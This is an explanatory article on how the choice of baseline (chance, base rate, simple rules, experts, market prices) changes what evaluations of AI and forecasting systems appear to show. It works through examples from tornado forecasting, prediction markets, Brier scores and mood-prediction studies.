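# How the choice of baseline changes what AI evaluations show

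## What a baseline is and why chance is an easy one to beat

A baseline is the score or method that evaluators compare a system's result with. A score of "55% correct" on a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means little until the reader knows what someone could have scored with less effort, or with none. The same result can look like a success or a failure depending on the baseline.

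A medical example shows how far apart the verdicts can be. Panaggio, Abrams and colleagues (2021), in *Can subjective pain be inferred from objective physiological data?*, trained models to estimate the pain of hospital patients with sickle cell disease from routine vital signs such as pulse and temperature. When they sorted pain into low, medium and high, their more accurate model gave the right label 54.7% of the time. Random guessing, with labels drawn in proportion to how often each one occurs, was right 48.3% of the time. Giving every patient the label "high pain" was right 63.2% of the time. The model beat guessing and lost to a rule that requires no look at the patient. (Panaggio and colleagues still had grounds for concluding that vital signs carry information about pain. On a measure of how well a method tells apart one low, one medium and one high case, the model scored 0.227, against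 0.167 for both the guessing and the constant label.)

### The main kinds of baseline

A chance baseline is the score expected from guessing without any information, such as by flipping a coin on a yes-or-no question. A system that beats it has picked up some signal, but chance is easy to beat because a coin flip ignores even how often the answer is yes.

The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in the relevant group. If it rains on 30% of April days in a town, the base-rate forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain every day in April. To beat that forecast, a system has to tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

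A simple rule makes predictions with little or no modelling, such as "always predict the most common outcome" or "same as last time", which meteorologists call persistence. Comparing a model with such a rule helps show whether the modelling was worth the effort. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of baseline that people often treat as one. A "trivial predictor" returns a constant or applies a fixed rule, while a "simple baseline" may learn from the data but uses a simpler class of model than the one under test. The gap in performance between the two can be large. The researchers had a language model write baselines for 36 prediction tasks from prominent journals, and the median baseline covered 95.5% of the distance from the trivial predictor to the published deep-learning result. Some of those baselines were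 not very simple (47 of the 157 working scripts used a neural-network library), so the result is better evidence about low-effort methods than about one-line rules.

The hardest trivial method to beat also depends on the metric. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026) re-tested models that predict whether a person would like a room warmer, cooler or unchanged. Always naming the most common answer did as well as the models on a metric that counts every response equally. On a metric that gives each of the three answers equal weight, drawing answers at random according to their estimated frequencies scored higher than the models.

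Expert judgement is a different kind of baseline, because an expert looks at the particular case and also knows the base rate and, usually, the simple rules. Comparing a system with experts shows whether it does better than the people a user would otherwise ask.

The last kind of baseline is a market price. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar, a price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a 30% probability. Traders can use base rates, expert opinion and the output of other models, so a system that beats the price probably has information that the traders lacked or misused. Prices change over time, so the evaluator must also choose when to take the price. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) uses both the closing price and the price at a model's training cut-off.

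Information is "priced in" when a market price already reflects it, so that knowing it earns nothing. A trader who correctly predicts an interest-rate cut that everyone expects makes no profit from it. Bernanke and Kuttner (2004), in *What Explains the Stock Market's Reaction to Federal Reserve Policy?*, measured this on 131 days between 1989 and 2002, using futures prices as the market's forecast of the rate. Stocks rose by about 1% on a surprise quarter-point cut and reacted "little, if at all" to the part of a change that futures traders had anticipated. Excluding six unusual days reduces the reaction to surprises by nearly half, but it remains statistically significant. On 20 March 2001 the Federal Reserve cut its rate by half a point, about what the futures market had expected, and stocks fell by more than 2%, so a trader who forecast the cut correctly and bought stocks could have lost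 money. The financial press attributed the fall to disappointed hopes of a bigger cut.

Base rates, good simple rules, expert judgement and market prices are all informed baselines because they use what is already freely known. They are listed here by how much information they use, but a baseline that uses more information isn't always more accurate, and an expert can do worse than a simple rule.

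### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists argued about the choice of baseline in the 1880s. In March 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing experimental tornado forecasts. Twice a day, he stated whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs the episode and pools his results for March, April and May into one table.

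| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months after his paper appeared, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%, without studying any weather records. That forecaster would have made 51 mistakes, compared with Finley's 95.

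Finley's forecasts did show some skill. Gilbert worked out how many hits luck alone would produce. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions, 51 of which had a tornado, should expect 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8 hits, while Finley had 28. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, applied a modern significance test to the same comparison and found the association far too strong for luck, though he added that this does not show the forecasts were useful to anyone. Percentage correct hides this skill. A constant forecast of no tornado scores higher than Finley on that measure, even though it never warns of one, because the measure counts a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad and because correct negatives make up nearly all of the total.

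Gilbert's remedy was to subtract the hits expected from luck and score only the remainder, which gave Finley 0.216 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught (55%) and subtracted the share of quiet occasions on which he raised a false alarm (2.6%), for a score of 0.523. In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle corrected the percentage itself. Random forecasts with Finley's totals would be right 94.7% of the time, which leaves 5.3 points to gain, and Finley gained 1.9 of them, or 0.355. (Doolittle thought little of this number and did not claim that it had "any scientific value". Meteorologists still use it, under the name of a later author who reinvented it.)

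All of these scores use chance as the reference forecast, and all are positive. If the reference is instead "always no tornado", Doolittle's kind of calculation gives 1 − 95/51, or −0.86.

H. H. Clayton came closest to the idea of an informed baseline when he argued in 1889 that people already know their local climate, so forecasts have value only to the extent that they beat a plain statement of well-known climatic facts. Meteorologists today partly follow him. Murphy explains that they use "skill" to mean accuracy relative to a standard of reference, commonly chance, persistence or climatology (the forecaster's word for the base rate).

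### Scoring probabilities

Finley gave yes-or-no forecasts. Many forecasters, and most AI systems that people test on forecasting, give probabilities, and those need a different score. The usual one comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

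Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) showed that a forecaster who states the same probability every time does best by stating the base rate, *p*. The event happens in a share *p* of cases, each with a squared error of (1 − *p*)², and fails to happen in a share 1 − *p*, each with a squared error of *p*². The average is *p*(1 − *p*). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, because each forecast is off by 0.5.

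These two formulas explain most of why chance is easy to beat. The expression *p*(1 − *p*) reaches 0.25 only when the event has a 50% chance of happening, and it shrinks as the event becomes rarer. At Finley's tornado rate of 1.8%, it is about 0.018. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.10 on such events would have less than half the error of a coin flip, but more than five times the error of someone who always forecast 1.8%.

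The score for chance depends on the method of guessing. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, while picking a random number between 0 and 1 scores about 0.333, the figure that *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, lists for a random predictor. Flipping a coin to choose between 0% and 100% scores 0.5. A claim to have beaten chance is therefore incomplete without a description of the guessing method.

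To express a result relative to a baseline, forecasters use a skill score:

skill = 1 − (system's score / baseline's score)

The skill score is the share of the baseline's error that the system removes. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines it generally as the gain over a reference forecast divided by the gain that a perfect forecast would bring. A perfect Brier score is 0, so the formula simplifies to 1 minus the system's score divided by the baseline's score. Brier's example had ten rain forecasts that score 0.095 on today's scale (he added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his published numbers are twice as large). It rained three times out of ten, so a constant forecast of 30% scores 0.21. The skill is therefore 1 − 0.095/0.21 = 0.55, which means the forecasts removed 55% of the baseline's error.

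A base rate computed from the test's own outcomes relies on a little hindsight, so it is slightly harder to beat than a baseline a forecaster could have used at the time. Nobody knew beforehand that it would rain on exactly three occasions out of ten. Brier also tried a constant 20%, as if from older climate records, which scores 0.22 and raises the skill to 0.57. The difference here is small, but it grows when the test period is unusual.

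When several naive methods are available, meteorologists generally agree that the evaluator should use the most accurate one as the baseline, according to Murphy's *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (1992). He pointed out that a weighted mix of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either one alone, and that researchers had known this for about thirty years with little effect on practice. Adopting the mix as the baseline would lower the published skill of many weather forecasts, even though the forecasts themselves would stay the same.

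The same gap between chance and the base rate appears in tests of language models, the AI systems that generate text. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without web search or background material. On the roughly 1,500 more recent questions, the base rate scored 0.216. Qwen 7B, a small open model, scored 0.234, which is better than always saying 50% (a skill of 0.06) but worse than the base rate (a skill of −0.08). Four Claude models from the company Anthropic scored between 0.183 and 0.192. That is 23 to 27% less error than always saying 50%, but only about 11 to 15% less than the base rate. Li and colleagues did not compare the models with Polymarket's prices or with experts, which are harder baselines to beat.

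### One model against four baselines

In an invented example, a model has a Brier score of 0.11 on a test where the event occurs on 20% of the questions. Experts who answer the same questions score 0.12, and the market price scores 0.10.

| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | Model's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip (always 50%) | 0.25 | 1 − 0.11/0.25 = 0.56 |
| Base rate (always 20%) | 0.16 | 1 − 0.11/0.16 = 0.31 |
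| Experts | 0.12 | 1 − 0.11/0.12 = 0.08 |
| Market price | 0.10 | 1 − 0.11/0.10 = −0.10 |

The model and its forecasts are the same in every row. Its developer could truthfully say that it has 56% less error than a coin flip, and a trader could truthfully say that it has 10% more error than the market's forecast, which anyone can look up. The model does worse than only the market, but its advantage shrinks most when the baseline changes from a coin flip to the base rate. It improves on the coin flip by 0.14, and anyone who knows that the event happens one time in five could get 0.09 of that, nearly two thirds, by forecasting the base rate every time.

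The bottom two rows are also the hardest to establish because they rest on differences of 0.01. In the test by Li and colleagues, the margin of error on a single model's score was about that large even with 1,500 questions. Comparing two forecasters question by question on the same set narrows the margin, but a short test could still easily show the wrong forecaster ahead in either row.

A model with a negative score against the market may still be useful. Combining its forecasts with the market price might improve on the price alone, which a skill score does not test. Many questions also have no market. In 1890 an author named Nichols proposed judging the Signal Service's forecasts by how much better people's decisions turned out than if they had relied on experience and ordinary weather signs. By that standard, the market row matters most to someone who can see the price, while a user who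 has only past frequencies would still gain a good deal from this model.

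## What the scoring mathematics says about beating a baseline

A contract that costs 90 cents and pays one dollar if an event happens is a fair bet when the event has a 90% chance. Someone who buys a hundred of these contracts, each on a separate event, will be right about ninety times. Ninety successes earn 10 cents each and ten failures lose 90 cents each, so the gains and losses are both nine dollars. The buyer makes no profit despite being right 90% of the time, and loses a little money after fees.

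If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, the average profit on it is the event's true probability minus the contract's price. A trader who pays 30 cents each for contracts on events that happen 40% of the time loses money on most of them but still earns an average of 10 cents per contract.

A forecast can make money when a more accurate one would lose it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Prophet Arena benchmark, gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60% and a price of 50 cents.

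| | Probability stated | Expected Brier score | Bet | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 45% | 0.2625 | against the event | −10 cents |
| Forecaster B | 90% | 0.33 | on the event | +10 cents |

A's forecast is closer to the truth than B's but falls on the wrong side of the price, while B's badly exaggerated forecast falls on the right side. Read as a forecast of 50%, the price would score 0.25, which is much better than B's score, yet B still profits by betting against it. This is because both forecasters bet a fixed amount, so only the side they bet on matters. If B had bet more when more confident, the exaggeration would have been dangerous.

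### Why prices leave something out

In *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), the economist Eugene Fama called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Competition pushes prices that way. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that if traders see a sign that an asset will be worth more, they buy the asset and bid up its price until the price reflects that sign.

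Taken literally, the idea that prices reflect all information leads to a contradiction. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) points out that if it were true, nobody would recoup the money they spent gathering information. People would then stop gathering it, and prices could no longer reflect it.

Their model has one risky asset. Traders can pay a fee to learn part of its return in advance, but the rest is unknowable. Some pay, and the others look only at the price, which the payers' trades have already moved. The supply of the asset also varies at random, so a trader who sees a high price can't tell whether good news or short supply caused it. As more traders pay, the price reveals more and the advantage of paying shrinks, until paying and not paying are equally attractive. Without the random supply, there is no stable outcome. If anyone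 pays, everyone can infer the information from the price, so each payer would do just as well by not paying. But if nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and someone can gain by paying if the fee is low enough.

Grossman and Stiglitz solved the model for traders with one particular attitude to risk and for bell-shaped uncertainty. As long as some traders pay and others don't, the share of the knowable part that the price fails to reveal is

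(e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where *c* is the fee, *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the variance of the knowable part divided by that of the unknowable part. If *ac* is 0.05 and *n* is 1, the price misses about 10.5% of what traders could have learned. Halving the fee brings this down to about 5%. The amount of random supply does not appear in the formula, because extra noise makes paying more attractive and just enough additional traders pay to cancel it out. The two economists offered the general version of these results only as conjectures.

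In *Efficient Capital Markets*, a sequel to the 1970 review, Fama (1991) accepted that the extreme version of the hypothesis is "surely false". He preferred a weaker version, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on any more of it would cost more than it earned. He thought a more serious problem was that testing whether a stock's price is right requires a model of what the stock ought to earn, so a failed test may mean either that the market is inefficient or that the model is bad. Trading studies try to address this with factor regressions, which estimate how much of a return comes from known kinds of risk. Prediction markets are simpler in this respect because every contract ends at zero or one.

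Grossman and Stiglitz's argument applies to prediction markets too. *ForesightFlow* (2026) notes that some mispricing has to persist to reward informed traders, and that case studies show prices failing to reflect what insiders know. A market price is therefore a hard baseline to beat, but not an unbeatable one. The theory suggests that a claimed advantage is more plausible for a system that does costly research or has information others lack than for one that relies on published news.

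### Subtracting the market's score leaves the ranking unchanged

An evaluator who wants to reward forecasters only for improving on the market might subtract each forecaster's Brier score from the market's. The difference is the forecaster's edge, which is positive when the forecaster scores better than the market.

Suppose that on one set of questions the market price has a Brier score of 0.10, forecaster A scores 0.08 and forecaster B scores 0.11. A's edge over the price is 0.10 − 0.08 = +0.02, and B's is 0.10 − 0.11 = −0.01. A leads B by 0.03, the same as the difference between their Brier scores. If the price had scored 0.05 instead, the edges would be −0.03 and −0.06. Both forecasters would score worse than the market, and A would still lead B by 0.03.

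The proof takes two lines. When everyone answers the same questions,

edge of A = price's average score − A's average score

edge of B = price's average score − B's average score

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the price's score and leaves B's score minus A's score. The same cancellation happens with any number of forecasters and any baseline, including a coin flip, so changing the baseline moves the zero point but doesn't change the forecasters' order. The skill score also keeps the order, because it divides every forecaster's score by the same positive number.

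*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, preprint, June 2026) sets out this proof and checks it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. The two rankings matched in every round. Vaticinus has a commercial interest in the subject. A footnote discloses that the preprint's authors develop forecasting systems, and Vaticinus advertises its own prediction engine on the same website as the preprint. This matters little for the proof, because anyone can check the algebra, but more for the preprint's main finding that language models add almost nothing to a market price. A company selling an alternative to those models benefits from that finding.

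The zero point is still useful. In one ForecastBench round, all 130 language-model entries had negative edges, which a table of Brier scores would show only if it included a row for the market price. But ranking by edge doesn't necessarily identify the forecasters who know something the market doesn't, since the top entry in that round had the market price in its prompt.

Subtracting the baseline's score from each forecaster's score does not change their order. Ranking them by betting profits can change it, as the example from Yang and colleagues shows. So can giving some questions more weight than others, or measuring how much each forecast improves a combined forecast that already includes the market price.

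### When forecasters answer different questions

The cancellation fails if forecasters choose their own questions. Suppose A answers nearly settled questions, on which the price scores 0.05 and A scores 0.06. B answers uncertain ones, on which the price scores 0.20 and B scores 0.18. A has a much better Brier score, but B has the better edge, at +0.02 against −0.01. Here the price measures how difficult the questions are. Yang and colleagues recommend using it this way because the same event can be very uncertain a week ahead and almost certain a few hours before it happens.

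The effect can be large. In one ForecastBench round, superforecasters, people selected for a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, each answered a different selection of questions. Among the 23 who answered enough market questions to analyse, Vaticinus Research found a correlation of only 0.36 between the rankings by edge and by Brier score.

Statisticians can also adjust for difficulty without using a price. They treat each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect, and estimate both from questions that several people answered. The price is then redundant again, because its score on a given question is the same for everyone who answered, so subtracting it changes only the question effect. For the 23 superforecasters, the adjusted edge and the adjusted Brier score agreed to within rounding error.

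This adjustment needs overlap between the questions that forecasters answer. In the example above, A and B have no question in common, so only the price connects them, and the comparison depends on how well the price's error measures difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, tested this on 423,396 forecasts. When the price's squared error on a question rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.67. Subtracting the price's full error therefore overcorrects, which makes forecasters who took the hard questions look better than they are.

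That is enough to reverse the result for A and B. The price's scores differ by 0.15, but a typical forecaster would do only about 0.10 worse on B's questions than on A's. Subtracting 0.10 from B's score gives 0.08, so A is ahead again with 0.06. In practice the problem may be small. Dominus estimated that it shifts the superforecasters' result by only 0.0006. The superforecasters' set had more questions of middling certainty and fewer that were nearly settled than the whole benchmark did, and the effects of these two differences nearly cancelled.

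### What a forecast adds to the price

A forecaster with a negative edge may still know something that the market doesn't. Economists test for this with a regression. Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, compared forecasts of US economic growth by fitting the actual outcomes on two forecasts at once:

outcome = constant + β × forecast 1 + γ × forecast 2 + error

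If forecast 2 contains nothing useful beyond forecast 1, its weight γ should be zero, and forecast 1 "encompasses" forecast 2. If each contains something useful that the other lacks, both weights should differ from zero. When forecast 1 is a market price and forecast 2 comes from an AI system, γ seems to test directly whether the system adds anything. Fair and Shiller required both forecasts to use only information from before the period they predict. Without that rule, a model with as many adjustable parameters as data points would reproduce the outcomes perfectly and receive all the weight, even if it could not forecast.

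A forecast can get a nonzero weight in the best combination without adding new information. Fair and Shiller give the example of an early forecast that makes full use of what anyone knows at the time. News then arrives, but only a third of the respondents to a later survey of forecasters take it into account, so the survey average moves a third as far as it should. The best combination is three times the survey average minus twice the early forecast, which triples the reaction to the news and leaves the old information unchanged. The early forecast gets a weight of −2 even though the survey contains all of its information. An AI system that uses only old news could get a nonzero weight in the same way if a market reacts too weakly to fresh news.

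*Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) adapts the method to probabilities and compares three versions of the regression: one with free weights, one whose weights must add up to one, and one that fixes the first forecast's weight at one. In its simulated examples, the three versions gave the same answer whenever the forecasts used their inputs efficiently. When they did not, the restricted versions could show a contribution where the free version showed none. Language models have a documented tendency to be overconfident, so the choice of version may well affect their results.

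The weights also become unstable when the two forecasts are close together. If the price is 60% and the forecast is 62%, any split of the weight between them gives an answer from 60% to 62%, so the outcome gives almost no evidence about which split is right. In an ordinary regression with two inputs, a correlation of *r* between them multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − r²). The multiplier is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9, and about 50 at 0.99. Fair and Shiller had this problem with two commercial forecasting firms, whose predictions were "too collinear for any strong conclusions to be drawn". *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, fitted outcomes on the system's forecast and the market price, with weights that had to add up to one. On one benchmark, the 95% intervals for the two weights ran from 0.42 to 1.00 and from 0.00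 to 0.58.

When Vaticinus Research split the questions of each ForecastBench round into random halves and estimated every entry's weight on both, the two rankings by weight had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. The low correlation is probably due more to the small number of questions, about 250 a round at most, than to the overlap between forecasts and prices, which the preprint emphasises. The variance multiplier it reports for a set of models that had the price in their prompts is only 1.6, which widens the margin of error by about a quarter.

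### The gain in log-likelihood

A forecaster's weight in the regression also depends on how it reports its opinion. Suppose a system starts averaging its own view with the price before it reports a number, using the log-odds scale of these regressions. Its weight doubles, because a given gap between its report and the price now reflects a gap twice as large between its own view and the price. The best combined forecast stays the same, so a measure based on the quality of that forecast avoids this problem.

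The measure that Vaticinus Research uses is the gain in log-likelihood. The log-likelihood of one outcome is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a certain and correct prediction, and more negative the worse the prediction was. The evaluator first fits the outcomes on the price alone, then on the price and the forecast together, and compares the totals:

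gain per question = (log-likelihood with price and forecast − log-likelihood with price alone) / number of questions

Gains are measured in nats. A gain of 0.01 nats means the combined model assigned about 1% more probability to the actual outcomes, as a geometric average over the questions.

An invented example shows how this differs from an edge. The price is 50% on every question in a long list, and half of the events happen. A forecaster says 80% on half of the questions and 20% on the rest. The events happen 60% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second. The forecaster is overconfident and has a Brier score of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the price, so the edge is −0.03. But the forecasts separate more likely events from less likely ones. The regression shrinks 80% to 60% and 20% to 40%, and the log-likelihood rises from −0.693 to −0.673 per question, a gain of 0.020 nats.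 The corrected forecasts have a Brier score of 0.24, better than the price. Someone who copied the price would have an edge of zero, which is better than this forecaster's, but would also have a gain of zero.

The example also fits Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the Brier score, which Li and colleagues apply to language models. The score equals uncertainty (how balanced the outcomes are) plus unreliability (how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies) minus resolution (how well the forecasts separate groups with different outcome frequencies). For the overconfident forecaster this is 0.25 + 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.28. The regression corrects the unreliability and keeps the resolution, so a forecast can show a gain even though a user would have to correct it before acting on it. For that reason, the Vaticinus preprint recommends reporting the gain alongside the Brier score.

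Small samples inflate the gain. Adding any variable to a regression improves its fit to the data at hand, even if the variable is just random numbers. In standard theory, the average spurious gain is 1/(2N) for N questions, which the evaluator can subtract. But the spurious gain varies from test to test, so subtracting the average doesn't always remove all of it. If the questions are independent, a useless forecast will show a gain above about 1.92/N, before the subtraction, in one test out of twenty.

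| Questions | Average gain from a useless forecast (nats) | Gain that one useless forecast in 20 exceeds (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 40 | 0.013 | 0.048 |
| 250 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |

In the Vaticinus data, the number of settled questions per round fell from about 250 in the early rounds to between 40 and 100 in 2026, so the newest models had the most inflated results. Subtracting 1/(2N) removed about three quarters of the language models' average gain. The researchers also fitted the regressions on half of the questions in one round, and the gain on the other half was again close to zero. This test slightly understates the gain, because the weight fitted to a useless forecast is never exactly zero and makes predictions on new questions a little worse.

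The gain is no better than the weight at ranking individual systems. Systems' gains on one random half of the questions had a correlation of only 0.09 with their gains on the other half, and the preprint uses the gain only for groups. Pooling hundreds of models helps less than you might expect from such a large sample, because they all answer the same questions and one surprising outcome affects all of them at once.

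A positive gain may also come from correcting biases in the price rather than from adding new information. The first regression allows for simple biases, such as prices that are all a little too close to 50%. It does not allow for subtler ones, such as long shots being overpriced in politics but not in sport. The researchers tried to remove more of the bias by recalibrating the price beforehand, but with one round of questions this added so much noise that even the language models appeared to contribute.

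### Paired tests and lucky winners

Before asking whether a system adds to a baseline, an evaluator may want to know which of the two scores better. If both answered the same questions, the right test is a paired one. The evaluator takes the difference between their scores on each question and tests whether the average difference is too large to be due to chance.

Pairing scores by question works because much of the variation in scores comes from the questions. A surprising election result, for example, worsens almost every forecaster's score. Suppose two forecasters' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions and a correlation of 0.9. Over 500 questions, treating the scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.0095 for the difference, so a lead of 0.01 could easily be chance. The paired calculation gives 0.0030, which puts the same lead more than three standard errors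 from zero. Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, but ten contracts on the same election provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than ten.

The conclusion a paired test supports depends on what the model is compared with. Li and colleagues treat the comparison with the base rate as a test of whether a model adds any predictive information, and the paired comparison of two models as a test of whether switching from one to the other would improve the score.

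Testing many systems against the same baseline produces some winners by luck. If a system is exactly as good as the baseline, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between them will still lie entirely above zero 2.5% of the time. Among 90 independent systems like this, the chance that at least one appears to win is about 90%, and the best would typically appear to beat the baseline by about two and a half standard errors.

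Dominus examined 527 ForecastBench entries that each had at least 50 settled market questions. Of these, 437 were significantly worse than the market price, which left 90 whose true edge could plausibly be zero. If all 90 had no true edge, luck alone should produce about 2.2 apparent winners. The two observed were the AI system Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast.

Dominus then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results that pass. It uses each entry's p-value, which is the chance of a result at least that good if the true edge is zero. With 527 entries and a 5% limit, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0001, the second smallest can be up to twice that, and so on. Cassi had 0.004 and the superforecasters had 0.017, so neither passed. The test was harsher than necessary because Dominus estimated the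 p-values from 2,000 random resamples of each entry's questions. This method cannot produce a value below 0.0005, so a single outstanding entry would have failed however good it was. Cassi and the superforecasters were well above that minimum and would have failed anyway.

Dominus argues that these two results can fairly be read without the correction, because other people had publicly named both candidates before the analysis. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which attracted attention by scoring well on the same benchmark. New questions would be a better test than any correction, because a system with no real edge is about as likely to do worse than the price on them as to beat it again.

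## Published results re-run against simple rules

When a published study compares a new system only with guessing or another weak baseline, other researchers can add the missing comparison. Some repeat the experiment with a better baseline, while others count how many papers in a field used a fair one. Researchers have checked hospital prediction models and trading systems this way. One of the clearest examples concerns mood.

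### Mood and each person's average

In *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) examined attempts to infer people's mood or stress from their phones. Such a system might alert a clinician when a patient is getting worse, so it has to detect changes within one person. But the moods people report tend to vary little from day to day and a lot from person to person, so a system can score well by learning only the differences between people.

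Suppose Ann rates her happiness 7 or 9 out of ten, equally often, and Ben rates his 2 or 4, also equally often. Predicting their joint average of 5.5 for both every day gives an average squared error of 7.25. Predicting 8 for Ann and 3 for Ben reduces it to 1, which removes 86% of the error without distinguishing good days from bad ones. In real data, DeMasi and colleagues found that predicting each person's own average can explain over 80% of the variance of some mood measures.

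The researchers compared machine learning with two baselines. A population baseline gives everyone the same answer, such as the group's average or most common mood. A personal baseline gives each person their own average or most common mood. The researchers used two public datasets that combine phone GPS records with people's daily ratings of their stress or happiness. One followed students at an American university for a semester, and 15 of them had enough data to use. The other covered people affiliated with another American university and their families, and 31 had enough data. The researchers turned each day's GPS record into measures such as time spent at home, number of places visited and how routine the day was, then trained several standard types of model on each person's data.

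These models had much less error than the population baseline, which is the comparison that makes such systems look successful. For the comparison with the personal baseline, DeMasi and colleagues proposed a measure called user lift:

user lift = error of the personal baseline − error of the model

They calculate the lift separately for each person, because the model can do worse than the guess for some people even when the average is good. They then test whether the average lift is above zero.

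| Prediction | Personal baseline's error | Model's error | Average user lift | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: stressed or not | 29.2% | 29.1% | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| Families: happy or not | 16.5% | 18.7% | −2.2 | 0.97 |
| Families: stressed or not | 25.2% | 23.4% | 1.8 | 0.24 |
| Students: level of stress | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.03 | 0.99 |
| Families: level of happiness | 0.81 | 0.83 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
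| Families: level of stress | 1.10 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 1.00 |

None of the six lifts was significantly above zero. The negative lifts in the bottom three rows probably reflect an advantage in how the baseline was calculated, rather than harm from the models. DeMasi and colleagues calculated each personal average from all of a person's days, including the day they were scoring, while the models had to predict each day without having seen it. Everyone had at least 30 days of data, so averaging only a person's other days would raise the baseline's error by up to about 3%, which is about the size of the negative lifts. The models seem to have learned little beyond each person's average.

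DeMasi and colleagues searched for studies since 2010 that used sensors to predict people's repeated reports of mood or stress. About 77% did not report a personal baseline, so readers could not tell whether the algorithm improved on one. Where DeMasi and colleagues could calculate the improvement, it was usually small and sometimes negative. Only one study had tested statistically whether its algorithm beat each person's historical average, and the algorithm did not.

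The audit is stronger evidence than the experiment. DeMasi and colleagues trained their own models on the two datasets instead of re-running published ones, and with 15 people in one dataset and 31 in the other, they could easily have missed a small benefit. None of the participants belonged to a clinical group, and people with mood disorders may vary more from day to day, which would make the personal baseline easier to beat.

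Allgaier and Pryss (2024) later made a similar comparison on more data in *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning*. They used seven datasets from health apps that their team had helped develop, covering tinnitus, Covid symptoms, stress, and mental and physical health. The task was to predict a user's next answer, typically between eight hours and two weeks ahead. They compared a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, with simple rules such as "same as this user's last answer" and "this user's usual answer".

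When the forest was validated on users it had not trained on, it ranked 3.57 on average among the eight approaches, slightly behind the last-answer rule at 3.29. When users were assigned to the test at random instead of by sign-up date, the forest ranked ahead of the rule, at 3.06 to 3.46. The two are best regarded as about equal, though Allgaier and Pryss had not tuned the forest, so a better model might win. The rules that didn't take into account who was answering came last in both versions. Predicting the user's last answer was the best simple rule on four datasets, and predicting their usual answer was best on the other three, so an evaluator who tries only one may choose the one that is easier to beat.

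### Benchmarks with part of the question removed

Random guessing on a language benchmark with four options per question scores 25%, but a model may do better without seeing the question if the wrong options are shorter, vaguer or odder than the right one. To measure this, researchers hide the question and show the model only the options. If it gets 45% right, then a score of 60% on the full test is 35 points above chance but only 15 points above what the model can score from the options alone.

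The best-known early results come from sentence inference. Each item has two sentences, and the system must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the second sentence alone, which should make the task impossible. It was right on about 67% of one large dataset and 53% of another. Always giving the most common label scores about a third on each. The crowd workers who wrote the second sentences often produced a contradiction by adding a word such as "no" or "nobody".

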